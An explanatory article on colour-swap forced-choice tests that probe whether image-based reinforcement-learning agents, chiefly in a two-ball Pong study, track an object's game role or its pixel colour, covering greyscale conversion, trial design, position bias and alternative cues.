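# Colour-swap tests of whether a reinforcement-learning agent follows an object's role or its pixel values

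## What the test asks

A colour-swap test checks whether an agent that has learned to play a game from images goes after an object because of what the object does in the game or because of its colour on the screen. The experimenter offers the agent two objects that differ in both respects, lets it reach only one of them, and records which one it takes. The experimenter then swaps the two colours and repeats the trials.

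In ordinary Pong, two paddles bat a ball back and forth, and a side scores when the ball gets past the opposite paddle. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2026) adds a second ball. The usual ball, B1, is white, and the agent gains a point when B1 passes the opponent and loses one when it lets B1 through. The added ball, B2, is yellow, and in the version of the game labelled v1 it brings no reward whatever happens to it. After training on v1, an agent might go for the white ball in nearly every rally and neglect the yellow one. (The real agents favoured B1 but still hit B2 some of the time.) Such an agent could have learned to return the ball that scores or to return the white ball, and its score would be the same either way.

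The problem with scores is general. Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024) wrote in the first version of the Pong study, *Revealing the learning process in reinforcement learning agents through attention-oriented metrics*, that the score gives "a very limited view" of an agent's development. They pointed to agents that had performed alike in training but then performed very differently in testing.

### From pixels to actions

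Reinforcement learning is a way of training a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation of its environment (here, the game), takes an action such as moving its paddle up, and gets back a number, the reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the reward signal as what defines the agent's goal, and a policy as a mapping from states to actions. In plainer words, the policy is the rule that turns what the agent sees into what it does. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the aim of training as finding the policy π with the highest expected sum of rewards:

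V_π(s₀) = E[ Σ_t R(s_t, a_t) | s₀ ]

Here s₀ is the starting state, s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, R is the reward, and E is the average over all random outcomes. Only reward enters the formula, so two policies that collect the same reward are equally good by this measure, however they choose their actions.

The observation is a grid of numbers. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), a study of maze-running agents, explains that a colour image usually consists of three grids, one each for red, green and blue, with values between 0 and 255. Yellow is red plus green with no blue. The yellow ball in Pong has the values (255, 255, 0), and the white ball has (236, 236, 236).

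Many agents never receive those three grids, however. The standard preparation for Atari games converts each frame to greyscale, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks four frames together, since a single frame does not show which way a ball is travelling. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) sets out this process step by step. The Pong agents also got their input in this form, so at each step they received 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 brightness values, with no information about hue.

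A convolutional neural network turns this block into an action. Small filters slide over the image and respond to local patterns such as edges or bright squares. Later layers combine those responses into a score for each possible action.

Training adjusts the numerical weights in these layers so that actions which led to reward become more likely. A training run starts from random weights and ends with a network that the experimenter can freeze and test. The random choices in a run depend on a number called the seed. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze experiments, the seed determined both the starting weights and the training levels, and agents that differed only in their seed sometimes preferred different objects. A finding about one agent may therefore not hold for an agent trained with another seed. According to *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of how much Atari agents vary, researchers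 often train several agents with different seeds for this reason. The study uses the term "seeded model" for each trained agent.

### Role, pixel value and cue

An object's role is what it does in the game: the reward it brings, how it moves and what it interacts with. (Some papers call this the object's "identity" or "game meaning".) Its pixel value is the number or numbers that encode its colour or brightness in the image the agent receives. A difference that is obvious to a person at a monitor may be small or absent in that image after conversion to greyscale.

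A cue is any difference in the agent's input by which it could tell the two objects apart. It can be pixel value, size, position, a path of motion, or the behaviour of something else on the screen. In ordinary Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height indicates the ball's height. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe agents that appeared to follow the ball but had come to rely on the opponent's paddle. The agents played worse when an experimenter hid the opponent or changed how it moved.

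Part of an object's role is invisible to the agent. No label on a ball marks it as worth a point, and a frozen network does not use the reward when it picks an action. To recognise the scoring ball after a change of colour, the agent has to use some other cue that went along with scoring during training. "Role-following" therefore means only that the agent chooses the object with the same role whatever its colour. The term describes behaviour and leaves open whether anything inside the network corresponds to the idea of a scoring ball. "Colour-following", likewise, means choosing the object with the same colour whatever its role.

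### Why training leaves the question open

In v1 the ball that scores is white in every frame of every training game. Consider two policies, one that goes to the scoring ball and one that goes to the white ball, and suppose they are otherwise equally skilled. On any frame that occurs in training they pick the same ball and so take the same action. The same action leads to the same next frame (or the same odds over next frames), where they agree again. Over a whole game the two policies produce the same play and collect the same reward:

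V_role = V_colour

Because this equality is exact, the reward contains no information that could push the network from one rule towards the other. Longer training on the same game does not help, and a perfect score would not show which rule the agent had learned. The rules differ only for a yellow ball that scores or a white ball that doesn't, and the agent has seen neither.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when two such rules stop leading to the same behaviour. They trained agents on a running-and-jumping game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "run to the end" were perfectly correlated. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this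 problem, as one would expect if the agents had lacked evidence against the wrong rule. Training on v1 provides no such evidence about colour, because no ball changes colour there.

So something other than reward must determine which rule an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect it to be whichever rule is easier for the particular network and training method to learn. That is plausible, but it helps with prediction only if one knows which rule is easier, and the evidence on colour is mixed. In one of their experiments, agents trained to reach a yellow line usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line, which seems to show a preference for colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on mazes with a single kind of goal object and then offered them pairs of objects, where their behaviour was "unconstrained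 by the training objective". Shape tended to influence those agents' choices more than colour did. Both experiments compared colour with shape, which is another visible property, so they bear only loosely on whether an agent will follow colour or role, and that has to be tested for each agent and game.

### What each rule predicts

Suppose the experimenter freezes a trained network and swaps the colours of the two balls, changing nothing else in the game. B1 still scores but is now yellow, and B2 is still worthless but is now white. A role-follower keeps taking B1, while a colour-follower switches to B2 because it is now the white ball.

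The test uses forced-choice trials, in which the agent can reach either of the two objects but not both. The choice frequency for an object is the share of trials in which the agent takes it. For example, an agent might take B1 in 90 of 100 trials with the original colours. After the swap, it should still take B1 in about 90 trials if it goes purely by role, but in only about 10 if it goes purely by colour and takes one ball or the other in every trial. An agent that weighs both would fall in between, but so would one that plays badly because the new colours are unfamiliar. An intermediate result is therefore hard to interpret without other evidence.

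Even a clean result can mislead, because a careless design can guarantee either outcome in advance. If image preprocessing has already erased the difference between the two colours, swapping them doesn't change the agent's input, so its choice will stay the same whatever it has learned. If colour is the only cue that separates the balls, the agent cannot follow the role, and its choice must reverse. The network must also stay frozen during the test. An agent that trains again with the new colours can learn to chase yellow, and it will then appear to follow the role while relying entirely on colour.

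### Why the answer matters

The two rules produce the same behaviour as long as the game looks the way it did in training, but they can produce very different behaviour when its appearance changes. An agent that follows colour would, in a real game of v1 with the recoloured balls, skilfully chase the worthless ball and lose a point each time the scoring ball went by. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from ordinary incompetence and regard it as potentially more dangerous, because the agent is still capable but pursues the wrong goal.

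Changes in appearance do impair trained agents. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on 15 rebuilt Atari games, then tested them on altered versions with no further training. Exchanging sprites (the small pictures that a game draws for its objects) without changing the gameplay broke pixel-based agents on several of the games. Blüml and colleagues tested people as well as agents. More than 120 volunteers each practised one Atari game and then played a variation of it, usually one with a new colour scheme or easier rules. Human scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. Agents trained with IMPALA, which held up best among the tested methods that learn directly from pixels, lost more than half their performance on 10 of the same 15.

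These results show that appearance affects the agents' performance. They don't show which rule an agent was following, because a score can drop for many reasons. For example, the network may be chasing the wrong object, or it may no longer recognise any object. Some of the variations also changed the rules of the game, which makes the cause of a drop even harder to identify. A forced choice between two objects is a narrower measurement, but it is better suited to testing which rule an agent follows.

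### The order of the steps

The experimenter first sets up a choice in which the agent can reach either object but not both. The experimenter then lists the cues in the processed image that the network receives, rather than those in the picture on the monitor. The list shows whether a colour swap can distinguish between the rules the agent might be following in this game, and whether some other difference between the objects needs to be removed first.

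The experimenter then decides whether to swap the colours on a frozen network or before training new ones, because the two tests answer different questions. Next, the experimenter counts choices under both colourings and checks whether any change is larger than chance would produce. Agents differ from seed to seed, so the procedure has to run on many of them, and the results should show each agent as well as the average. Finally, the experimenter compares the outcome with other evidence, such as the agent's score in recoloured versions of the full game and measurements of which parts of the image most influence its network.

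## Setting up a choice between two objects

Beylier and colleagues introduced their forced-choice test, the Dual Ball Discrimination Test, in June 2024 and used it again in the 2026 journal version of the study. The test sends both balls towards an agent that has already learned one of three custom Pong games. If the agent takes one ball and lets the other go, the meaning of that choice depends on what the balls did in the game it learned.

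### The three Pong games

The games v0, v1 and v2 share a field of 84 by 84 pixels. A paddle moves up or down by 2 pixels per frame. A ball moves 4 pixels per frame across the field and 2 pixels per frame up or down. B1 bounces off the walls and both paddles in every game, and the opponent always wins at 21 points. The rest differs:

| Game | B1 | B2 | Agent wins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | +1 when it passes the opponent, −1 when it passes the agent | absent | 21 points |
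| v1 | as in v0 | bounces like B1 but pays nothing | 21 points |
| v2 | as in v0 | +1 when the agent hits it, −1 when it passes the agent; flies through the opponent's paddle | 41 points |

The balls have the same colours in v1 and v2, so if agents trained on the two games choose differently, the cause must be what the balls did during training. A difference alone doesn't show whether the agents follow role or colour, since a v1 agent could have learned to take the white ball and a v2 agent the yellow one.

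Now let both balls reach the agent's side at once, so far apart that it can return only one. In v1 the better choice is obvious, because missing B1 costs a point and missing B2 costs nothing. In v2 it takes a little arithmetic. Hitting B2 brings a point at once, but the agent loses a point for B1. Hitting B1 brings nothing yet and costs a point for B2, though the returned ball may later get past the opponent. If q is the probability that it does, and one ignores the rest of the rally, the two choices are worth:

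take B2: +1 − 1 = 0

take B1: −1 + q

Since q cannot exceed 1, B2 is at least as good a choice as B1, and usually better. Training also discounted rewards by 1% per step of delay, which lowers the value of B1 slightly further. So it is sensible for a v2 agent to favour B2. In v1, unlike the other two games, only one ball gives a reward.

The agents learned with A2C (advantage actor-critic), a common training method. The network's actor output gives a probability for each action, and its critic output estimates how much reward is still to come. When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, training makes that action more likely in similar situations. All the Pong agents had the same architecture, with three convolutional layers followed by a layer of 512 units. Each agent started from different random weights and learned from 100 copies of its game running in parallel.

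### Why ordinary play is not enough

A simpler test would be to let a v1 agent play and count its hits on each ball, but ordinary play seldom makes the agent give up one ball for the other. If the balls arrive 15 frames apart, the paddle can travel 30 pixels in between, more than a third of the height of the field, so the agent can often return both. Hitting B2 doesn't lower the score as long as the paddle gets back in time for B1. An agent that ignores B2 may therefore reach the same score as one that goes after both balls whenever it can. According to Beylier and colleagues, their v1 agents had not learned to ignore B2 fully even though they achieved an optimal score.

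The opening of each rally is an exception. Both balls start in the middle of the screen and travel in the same horizontal direction, which the game picks at random, but in opposite vertical directions. Beylier and colleagues point out that this forces the agent to choose between them at the first hit. The timing supports this, since a ball takes about 10 frames to reach the agent's side from the middle, and in that time two balls that started at the same height move about 40 pixels apart.

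These openings would still make a poor test. They all have nearly the same geometry, and the published rules don't specify whether B1 always goes the same way. If it always went up, an agent could learn to move up at the start of a rally without telling the balls apart. The paddle's position also depends on how the last rally ended. After the first hit, the agent's play determines which situations it meets next, so two agents with different habits face different series of choices. Comparing their counts would then mix up what each agent prefers with what it happened to encounter.

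### The hundred trials

For the forced choice, Beylier and colleagues generated 100 trajectories with various starting positions and velocities. In each, the two balls reach the agent's horizontal position at the same moment, and the vertical gap between them is larger than the paddle's length.

It is easy to check that these two conditions are enough. Let L be the length of the paddle, p the height of its centre, and y₁ and y₂ the heights at which the balls arrive. The paddle touches a ball only if the ball arrives within L/2 of p. It can touch both only if some position p lies within L/2 of both heights, which requires

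|y₁ − y₂| ≤ L

If the gap between the balls is larger than the paddle's length L, the paddle can't touch both at once, and because the balls arrive at the same time, the agent can't hit one and then move to the other. This treats the balls as points. If each ball has height b and the game counts a hit whenever a ball's edge meets the paddle, the gap between the balls' centres has to exceed L + b.

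An experimenter can build such trials backwards by choosing two arrival heights that are far enough apart, placing the balls there, and running their motion in reverse, including any bounces off the walls, for as many frames as the trial should last. The trial then starts from the resulting positions. Since the agent receives four frames at a time, the balls should already have been moving for four frames when it takes its first action. Otherwise its first inputs would contain motion that never occurs in the game.

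### What the agents chose

In the journal version, 20 trained agents from each game each went through the 100 trials, for a total of 2,000 choices per game. Beylier and colleagues report that the ball agents hit most often was consistently the one that had received the most attention, meaning its pixels had the larger measured influence on the network. This was B1 for v1 agents and B2 for v2 agents, though v1 agents still hit the worthless B2 on some trials.

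How often they did so is harder to establish, because the study plots the choice frequencies but gives no numbers in its text. The omission matters because "still hit B2" could describe an agent that takes B2 in 5 trials out of 100 or one that takes it in 40, and those agents have learned different things.

The 2024 versions plot each agent's relative preference for B1 against its relative attention to B1, and the v1 and v2 agents form separate clusters. This is good evidence that the two games produce different choices, but weaker evidence that attention predicts an individual agent's choices. The two clusters would appear even if attention and choice were unrelated among agents trained on the same game.

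Beylier and colleagues take the hits on B2 as confirming that v1 agents had not learned to ignore that ball. This fits the rewards, because most hits on B2 are harmless in ordinary play and training gives the agent little reason to avoid them. On a forced-choice trial, however, every hit on B2 means that the agent missed B1, which would lose it a point in a real game, so these hits are errors by the standard of v1. Some of them may have happened simply because B2 was closer to the paddle or B1 was out of reach, rather than because the agent had not learned to ignore B2.

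The study also tested v0 agents as a baseline. They had never encountered a second ball, so any preference they showed for B1 could not come from learning that B2 is worthless. It might come from B1's familiar colour, for instance. A v1 agent's preference for B1 is evidence of what it learned from v1 only to the extent that it differs from the v0 agents' preference.

### Where to put the objects

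A frozen network that always takes its highest-rated action responds to the same start in the same way every time, so running one start 100 times gives only one distinct observation. Sampling actions from the actor's probabilities adds some variation, but the trials still cover only one situation. The starts have to vary if the result is to be about the two balls in general. The variation should have limits, though, because the balls had fixed speeds during training, and an agent may miss a much faster ball for reasons unrelated to preference. Beylier and colleagues do not give the range of velocities in their trials.

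Even when starting positions vary, a position bias can still make an agent appear to prefer one object. If an agent always moves to the upper ball, and B1 happens to be the upper ball in 70 of 100 trials, the agent will take B1 in those 70 trials and appear to have a clear preference for it. Running every start twice, with B1 and B2 exchanging their whole trajectories the second time, corrects this because the agent then takes B1 in exactly half the trials. The exchange also balances which ball starts nearer and, in games where the objects can't arrive at exactly the same time, which one arrives first.

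The pairs also expose the bias itself. An agent that takes B1 in both halves of a pair is choosing by ball, while one that takes B1 once and B2 once is choosing by position.

Beylier and colleagues don't report pairing their trials like this. If the higher ball was picked at random for each trajectory, B1 would usually have been the higher one in 40 to 60 of the 100 trials. An imbalance of that size could not create a strong preference, but it could distort a weak one, such as the slight preference for B2 that one might expect in v2.

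An older experiment shows what can happen when position is not balanced. *Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018) placed agents in a simulated psychology laboratory, where they faced a large virtual monitor and responded by turning their gaze to an object on it. In one task, looking at a target gave a reward of 2 and looking at a lure gave a reward of 1. The trial ended as soon as the agent looked at either. Agents trained with a target and a lure of equal size tended to learn to pick the target. When the lure was larger, they tended to settle on the lure and so missed half the available reward.

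The task description puts the target on the left and the lure on the right, so an agent that reliably picked the target may have learned only to look left. Position can't explain the effect of size, because the sides were the same in both versions. But the experiment doesn't show how the successful agents recognised the target. The size effect also matters when designing other choice tests, because an agent may favour the larger of two objects for its size, whatever its colour or reward.

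### Making both choices equally easy

Balls that are equally far from the paddle are equally easy to reach. To meet a ball arriving D pixels above its centre, a paddle of length L must travel D − L/2 pixels, which takes (D − L/2)/2 frames at 2 pixels per frame. A 12-pixel paddle needs 10 frames to meet a ball arriving 26 pixels above its centre, and the ball covers 40 pixels in that time. So a ball that started much closer to the paddle than the middle of the field would be out of reach even for a perfect player.

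The safest arrangement puts the paddle halfway between the heights at which the two balls arrive. Moving doesn't reduce the reward in Pong, so distance matters mainly because it takes time to cover. An agent that reacts a few frames late can still catch the near ball but not the far one. In a game where the agent walks to an object, a longer walk also delays the reward, and discounting reduces the value of a delayed reward. Leibo and colleagues solved the same problem by making the agent look at a red cross in the centre of the screen at the start of each trial.

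Once the balanced trials have established a preference, the experimenter can estimate how strong it is by moving the paddle's starting point step by step towards the less favoured ball. This shows how much extra distance the agent will cover to reach the other one.

The rest of the screen should also stay the same from trial to trial, including the displayed score, because the score influenced which ball v2 agents hit.

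### When the agent takes neither object

A paddle can miss both balls because it stops halfway between them or starts too late, or because the agent doesn't respond to either ball. The experimenter has to decide how to treat such trials before looking at the results. When Beylier and colleagues examined their v2 agents more closely, they divided hits on B1 by hits on any ball, which leaves out every trial without a hit.

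This ratio leaves out trials in which the agent hits neither ball, so it can hide a serious failure. If an agent hits B1 in 45 of 100 trials, B2 in 5 and neither in 50, its ratio is 45/50, or 90%. An agent that hits B1 in 90 trials and B2 in 10 has the same ratio. Reporting all three counts avoids this problem. It is especially important after a colour swap, when the new colours may make the agent play worse without changing which ball it goes for.

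Psychlab has less of this problem because its trials have no deadline like the one a moving ball imposes. An episode lasts three simulated minutes and holds as many trials as the agent completes, so an agent that is slow to choose makes fewer choices. Other games can produce the opposite error, for instance when an agent in a maze touches an object only because it was on the way.

### Testing each object alone

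An agent that never takes B2 may be neglecting it or may be unable to reach it. Trials with a single object help to separate these explanations. The experimenter repeats every trajectory from the choice trials, first with B1 alone and then with B2 alone. If the agent returns B1 but lets B2 go by on the same trajectory, it evidently has the time and skill to reach that place and does not respond to B2 in the same way.

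However, removing a ball can create a scene the agent hasn't seen before. In v1, the balls return to the middle only when someone scores with B1. If B2 stays out of play after passing a paddle, as this rule suggests, v1 agents have often played with B1 alone on the screen but never with B2 alone. If they respond poorly to B2 alone, the unfamiliar scene might be the reason. One way to avoid this is to keep both balls on the screen and have the one not being tested fly away towards the opponent, which is common in the game.

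Experiments on animals introduce choices in a similar order. Leibo and colleagues describe how researchers trained macaques to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. The monkeys learned to look at a fixed point and then at a single target. Next, they looked at the single target while dots moved on the screen, and finally they chose between targets according to the direction of the dots. UNREAL, the agent in the Psychlab experiments, started with the full task and failed at every level of difficulty. Leibo and colleagues suggested that the intermediate steps might have helped.

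The failure did not reflect a general limit of reinforcement learning. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents whose networks carry information from one step to the next learned to judge moving dots, and their accuracy and response times varied with the strength of the motion, much as they do in primates. UNREAL's random choices therefore showed a lack of ability rather than indifference between the targets.

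Some newer test environments include the single-object stage. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) has a Y-shaped maze with food on only one path in the easier levels. The harder levels add a smaller piece of food on the other path, so the agent has to choose.

### Free foraging compared with forced trials

An experimenter can also leave the agent among many objects and count what it picks up, instead of forcing a choice. Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024), in *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, did this in a three-dimensional field built on the computer game Doom. Their agent's satiety ranged from 0 to 100 and fell steadily, and the agent died when its satiety reached 0. The reward at every frame was the current satiety. The field contained ten classes of object. Five were poisonous and took away 5 to 25 points of satiety, and the other five were nourishing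 and added 10 to 50. In the simplest version all the nourishing objects looked like red apples and all the poisonous ones like blue apples.

According to the study, an agent that can't tell the ten classes apart should pick up each with a frequency of 0.1. The trained agents clearly favoured red apples over blue ones, but they could not distinguish more nourishing red apples from less nourishing ones, since these looked the same. When the objects instead had striped patterns that differed between most classes, the agents tended to seek the most nourishing food and avoid the most poisonous. In the apple version, red apples were always nourishing, so the counts can't show whether an agent would keep choosing nourishing food if its colour changed.

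The counts are also hard to interpret because the supply changes. The field starts with more food than poison, and new objects of both kinds then appear at the same constant rate. As the agent eats the food, the share of poison rises. In a field of 60 nourishing and 40 poisonous objects, for example, grabbing at random would yield food 60% of the time. If the agent then ate 40 of the nourishing objects and none of the poisonous ones, and no new objects appeared, only 20 of the remaining 60 would be food, and grabbing at random would yield food 33% of the time. A fair baseline would have to track which objects were within the agent's reach at each moment. Forced trials avoid this difficulty because every trial offers one object of each kind, and taking one means giving up the other.

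Hunger is another complication, and free foraging is most useful for studying it. Some of the agents received their own satiety as an input, and they spent more than twice as much time standing still as agents without that input. In the recordings, they often stopped in front of food when they were nearly full and ate it later, which avoided waste because satiety could not rise above 100. Sokoloski and colleagues noticed this strategy only because the agents were free to wait. In a forced-choice trial with a time limit, the same pause would count as a failure to take either object.

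In 2018, Leibo and colleagues argued that rich game worlds make it "harder to assess what agents have in fact ended up learning", since an agent can often succeed in several ways. They proposed controlled trials like those in experimental psychology, which isolate one ability at a time. One of their tasks is a two-alternative forced choice, in which the agent sees two patterns of dots and has to indicate which contains concentric circles. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes a similar virtual laboratory, with experiments modelled on research into animal behaviour.

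This control limits a forced trial to one short decision, so it can't show whether an agent waits, comes back later or plans a route past several objects. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* instead studies agents in an open world with predators and patches of food that run out, using methods from neuroscience and from the study of animals in the wild.

A forced choice also measures only relative preference. An agent that takes B1 in 95 of 100 trials might ignore B2 completely, or it might hit B2 whenever it can do so without missing B1. Ordinary play and trials with B2 alone can distinguish these two cases. The limitation matters little for a colour swap, because an agent that follows role and one that follows colour would take different balls when they can't take both. Unfamiliar situations are a bigger concern. A v1 agent regularly faces two balls at the start of a rally, but some of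 the 100 trajectories may be unlike anything it met in training. A sensible precaution is to draw the trials' starting positions and speeds from the range recorded in the agent's ordinary games.

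## Finding which differences reach the agent

An agent that reliably takes B1 must be using at least one cue that distinguishes B1 from B2. Colour is the obvious cue, but the network's input may also contain differences that a person watching the game would not notice.

### Colour after the greyscale conversion

Beylier and colleagues passed their Pong frames through the Atari wrapper of Stable-Baselines3, an open-source library of reinforcement-learning methods. A wrapper is code that sits between the game and the agent and alters what the agent receives. According to Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers*, this one converts each frame with the image library OpenCV, using an option named COLOR_RGB2GRAY, and then resizes the result. OpenCV's *Color conversions* gives the formula for that option:

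grey = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

The three weights add up to 1, so neutral colours keep their value, and the white ball (236, 236, 236) gets a grey level of 236. The yellow ball (255, 255, 0) gets 0.299 × 255 + 0.587 × 255 = 225.9, which rounds to 226. The two balls look clearly different on a colour monitor, but in the agent's input they differ by 10 levels out of 255, or about 4% of the range.

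The gap is so small because the balls differ mostly in blue, which has the least weight. The yellow ball has 236 less blue than the white one, and this lowers its grey level by 26.9. It also has 19 more red and 19 more green, which together raise it by 16.8. Other colours end up much further apart, or not apart at all:

| Colour | R, G, B | Grey level |
|---|---|---|
| White ball | 236, 236, 236 | 236 |
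| Yellow ball | 255, 255, 0 | 226 |
| Pure green | 0, 255, 0 | 150 |
| Pure red | 255, 0, 0 | 76 |
| Dark green | 0, 130, 0 | 76 |
| Pure blue | 0, 0, 255 | 29 |

Pure red and the dark green look very different, but both have a grey level of 76, so swapping them would leave the agent's input unchanged. The Pong colours come close to having the same problem, since a slightly duller white ball of (226, 226, 226) would have exactly the same grey level as the yellow one.

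The formula also assumes that the first of a pixel's three numbers is red. If the image software stores blue first, as some does, the wrapper would read the yellow ball as (0, 255, 255) and give it a grey level of 179. The white ball would stay at 236, so the gap would be 57 levels instead of 10. Beylier and colleagues describe their frames as RGB, so the expected gap is 10, but printing a few values from the processed array is an easy way to check.

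A network could in principle learn to separate the balls by a brightness difference of 10 levels. A filter in the first layer computes a weighted sum of pixel values, and the yellow ball contributes 96% as much to that sum as the white one would in the same place. Later layers can amplify a difference of this size, but training may not lead the network to use it. When Beylier and colleagues tracked their agents' attention during training, the two balls were not clearly differentiated early on, and the distinction sharpened later. This pattern would be expected if the agents relied on a weak colour cue, but also if they eventually found some other cue, so it doesn't settle how they told the balls apart.

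### What resizing does to small objects

The wrapper's second step matters more for games that come at a higher resolution. Gymnasium's *Pong*, the documentation of a common version of the Atari game, lists frames 210 pixels high and 160 wide. After resizing to 84 by 84, each new pixel covers 2.5 × 1.9 ≈ 4.8 of the old ones, and the resizing method averages over that area. If an object of grey level g_o fills a fraction f of the new pixel, and background of grey level g_b fills the rest, the result is

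g = f·g_o + (1 − f)·g_b

The object therefore stands out from the background by f(g_o − g_b). The difference between two objects' colours is also multiplied by f. For a dot the size of one old pixel, f is about 0.21, so the 10-level difference between white and yellow shrinks to about 2 levels.

Averaging also makes brightness and size partly interchangeable. On a black background, a white object of grey level 236 that fills half a pixel gives that pixel a value of 118, the same as a grey object of level 118 that fills the whole pixel. An agent that seems to prefer the brighter of two small objects may have learned to prefer the larger one, or the reverse.

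A moving object's pixel values also change from frame to frame, because the share of each pixel that it fills changes. Against a background with a grey level of 90, a white ball that fills 93% of a pixel gives 0.93 × 236 + 0.07 × 90 ≈ 226, the same value as a yellow ball that fills the whole pixel. If the ball is only a pixel or two across after resizing, this variation can be larger than the colour difference under test.

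The custom Pong games avoid this because Beylier and colleagues drew them at 84 by 84 pixels. Resizing a frame to the size it already has doesn't change it, so the full 10 levels remain. They may not remain if someone repeats the test in the original Atari game.

The wrapper's max-pooling step can also interfere with a recoloured object. Stable-Baselines3 lists "max-pooling" of the two most recent frames, which means that the wrapper keeps the brighter value at each pixel. A bright ball on a dark background therefore appears at both its old and new positions. A ball darker than its background appears only where its two positions overlap, so it disappears from the input if it moves by more than its own width between the two frames. An experimenter who recolours a ball from light to dark may then believe that the agent is ignoring the ball when it was missing from the agent's input.

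### How much contrast and size matter

In *Visual Bias in Simulated Users* (2026), Selder, Beylier and colleagues found that brightness matters most when the agent has no other cues. They trained 247 simulated users, agents that move a model of a human arm by activating its muscles. The task was either to point at a target or to keep a fingertip on a moving one. The agents received greyscale images of 120 by 80 pixels. The researchers varied the brightness of the target, the background and, in some versions, a distractor that had the same shape as the target but didn't count towards success.

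When the distractor stood still in the pointing task, only brightness distinguished it from the target, and success fell as the two became more alike. When the distractor moved, the target's brightness made almost no difference to performance. (Agents in the moving version also received a 0.1-second history of frames, which they needed to detect motion.) This result doesn't carry over directly to Pong, because motion distinguishes a moving distractor from a stationary target, whereas B1 and B2 both move at the same speed.

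Selder and colleagues then changed the brightness values without further training. The agents performed best when the order of the values stayed the same, for example when the target remained darker than the distractor, even if the values had shifted. This matters for Pong because a colour swap keeps the two values but reverses their order. B1 goes from 10 levels brighter than B2 to 10 levels darker. If the network has learned "take the brighter ball", it will switch to B2, however small the gap.

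Agents trained with a black target on a black background did best in training and worst when the brightness changed, and even minor changes made pointing fail. They could presumably find the target in training because shading left some of its pixels not quite black. Selder and colleagues suggest that these agents may have learned to treat every non-zero pixel as an object and every zero as background, a rule that fails as soon as the background turns grey. This possible explanation is a reason to avoid pure black when recolouring or hiding an object in a test. Selder and colleagues recommend training on mid-range values for similar reasons.

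The fine detail of these results is less certain than the broad pattern. Each pointing agent completed 20 test trials, so a success rate of 70% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The experimenters repeated their first pointing experiments with three seeds, found little variation, and trained most of the remaining configurations only once. The large effects of a static distractor and of black objects appear across many configurations, so they don't depend on any single agent, but a difference between two neighbouring brightness values might well be due to chance.

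An object's size can matter by itself, as it did in the Psychlab experiments. Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in a version of their Pong game without changing the paddles. Even before training, the larger ball had more influence on the network, which could only be because it occupied more pixels. The agents then learned the game in about 2 million steps instead of 3 million. When they shrank all the objects, learning took about 5 million steps. A bigger ball is also easier to hit, so the faster learning can't be attributed to visibility alone. Each curve also averages only three agents.

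The same properties also influence agents that browse the web. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026) tested agents on shopping, travel and news sites, using 48 variants that changed an item's appearance on the page but not its meaning. Background contrast, item size and position all affected which item the agents clicked.

### Cues that remain when the colours change

In the custom Pong games, the best non-colour cue is probably the opponent's paddle. Beylier and colleagues programmed it to match B1's height, regardless of where B2 is. So whenever the balls are at different heights, the agent can identify B1 as the ball level with the opponent's paddle. The tracking can't be perfect, or no agent would have scored. A colour swap doesn't change this cue.

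The movement of the opponent's paddle is also informative. Both balls start a rally at the same height and then separate vertically. As B1 moves up, the paddle moves up with it, and four stacked frames are enough to show them moving in the same direction.

Some evidence suggests that the agents use the paddle. Blüml and colleagues had found Atari agents that relied on it to play ordinary Pong. In all three versions of the custom games, Beylier and colleagues found that the two paddles received the most attention after the balls. However, that attention could serve another purpose, because tracking the opponent also helps an agent get B1 past it.

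None of the published descriptions specifies what the opponent does during the forced-choice trials. If its paddle follows B1 in those trials too, the agent always has a reliable non-colour cue. If the paddle stands still, it will be closer to B1's height in some trials and to B2's in others, which would mislead an agent that depends on it. Beylier and colleagues have released code for their method, which is the natural place to check.

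In v2, the balls also behave differently at the opponent's end, where B1 bounces off the paddle and B2 flies through it. This identifies B2 unambiguously, but only while it is visible in the four stacked frames, which are the network's only memory. If these frames are consecutive, they show the last 12 pixels of a ball's horizontal travel, on a field 84 pixels wide. B2's passage through the opponent's paddle drops out of the input well before B2 reaches the agent's end.

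The wrapper's settings affect how long such a cue lasts. By default, Stable-Baselines3 gives the agent only every fourth frame. With that setting, the stack would cover 48 pixels of horizontal travel instead of 12. The balls in a forced-choice trial would also need to move for about 13 game frames, instead of four, before the agent's first input looked normal. The Pong study names the wrapper but doesn't state whether it kept this default.

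In v1, both balls bounce off both paddles, so their motion is less useful for telling them apart. The main remaining cues are the paddle that follows B1 and any regularity in how the balls start, such as B1 always setting off upwards.

### The displayed score

The score at the top of the screen doesn't identify either ball, but it can change which one an agent chooses. Beylier and colleagues reported this in June 2024, after noticing that v2 agents paid much more attention to the score than v0 and v1 agents did. Some v2 agents preferred B1 until their own displayed score came close to 40, then tended to choose B2. Others shifted from B1 to B2 once the opponent's displayed score exceeded 10.

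Beylier and colleagues describe the test behind this finding in an appendix. They set the agent's score to every value from 0 to 40 and the opponent's to every value from 0 to 20, which gives 861 combinations. Each of 50 agents went through the same 100 forced-choice trajectories for each combination, for a total of 86,100 trials per agent. The researchers then grouped the agents by how their choices varied with the score and found five groups, including examples of the two patterns above.

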